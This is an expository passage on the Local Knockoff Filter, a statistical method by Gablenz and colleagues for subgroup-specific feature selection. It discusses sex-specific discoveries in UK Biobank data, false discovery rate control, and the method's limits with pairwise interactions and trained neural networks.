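If the filter selects a feature in women but not in men, the feature may still have an effect in men that the filter missed. Suppose a variant has the same effect in both sexes and the filter detects it with probability 0.7 in women and 0.6 in men, independently. The variant will then appear in exactly one of the two lists 46% of the time.

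The UK Biobank results suggest that this happens often when the method always divides the sample by sex. Of the 484 regions the adaptive filter selected for the whole sample, the fixed version selected 127 only in women, 36 only in men and 24 in both. Many of the 163 regions it found in only one sex may affect both. The adaptive filter reduces the problem by dividing the sample only where the cloaked data suggest an interaction, but its theorem does not guarantee that the interaction is real.

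A region discovered in both sexes can still have a different effect in each. The adaptive filter selected five regions in both women and men. One of them, near the gene RSPO3, was the strongest result in the analysis, and earlier studies had reported a sex difference for that gene. The local hypotheses don't measure effect size, so comparing effects between the sexes would require a separate analysis.

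A variant of the filter uses the number of negative W's to test whether a feature is relevant in at least r subgroups. In simulations, this variant controlled the FDR even when Gablenz and colleagues evaluated its discoveries in a new population where the features that acted only through interactions had no effect. The global filter failed to control the FDR there because it also selected those features.

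### Pairs of features and trained networks

The Local Knockoff Filter tests combinations of a feature and the covariates, so it does not rank all pairs of features. Gablenz and colleagues leave interactions between two features for future work. An analyst could treat one feature as a covariate and test the others within the subgroups it defines. But to test all pairs among 30 features, the analyst would have to repeat this with each feature as the covariate, and the theorem would not apply to the combined list.

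Even then, the method would miss many non-additive interactions. For example, if the response is X₁X₂ plus noise, dividing people by the sign of X₂ gives two subgroups in which X₁ is relevant, although its effect is positive in one and negative in the other.

As with DeepROCK and Diamond, the hypotheses concern the data, not the internal function of a trained network. A network could provide the subgroups or the importance scores, but Gablenz and colleagues used the lasso and similar regressions, so they did not test how well the method works with neural networks.
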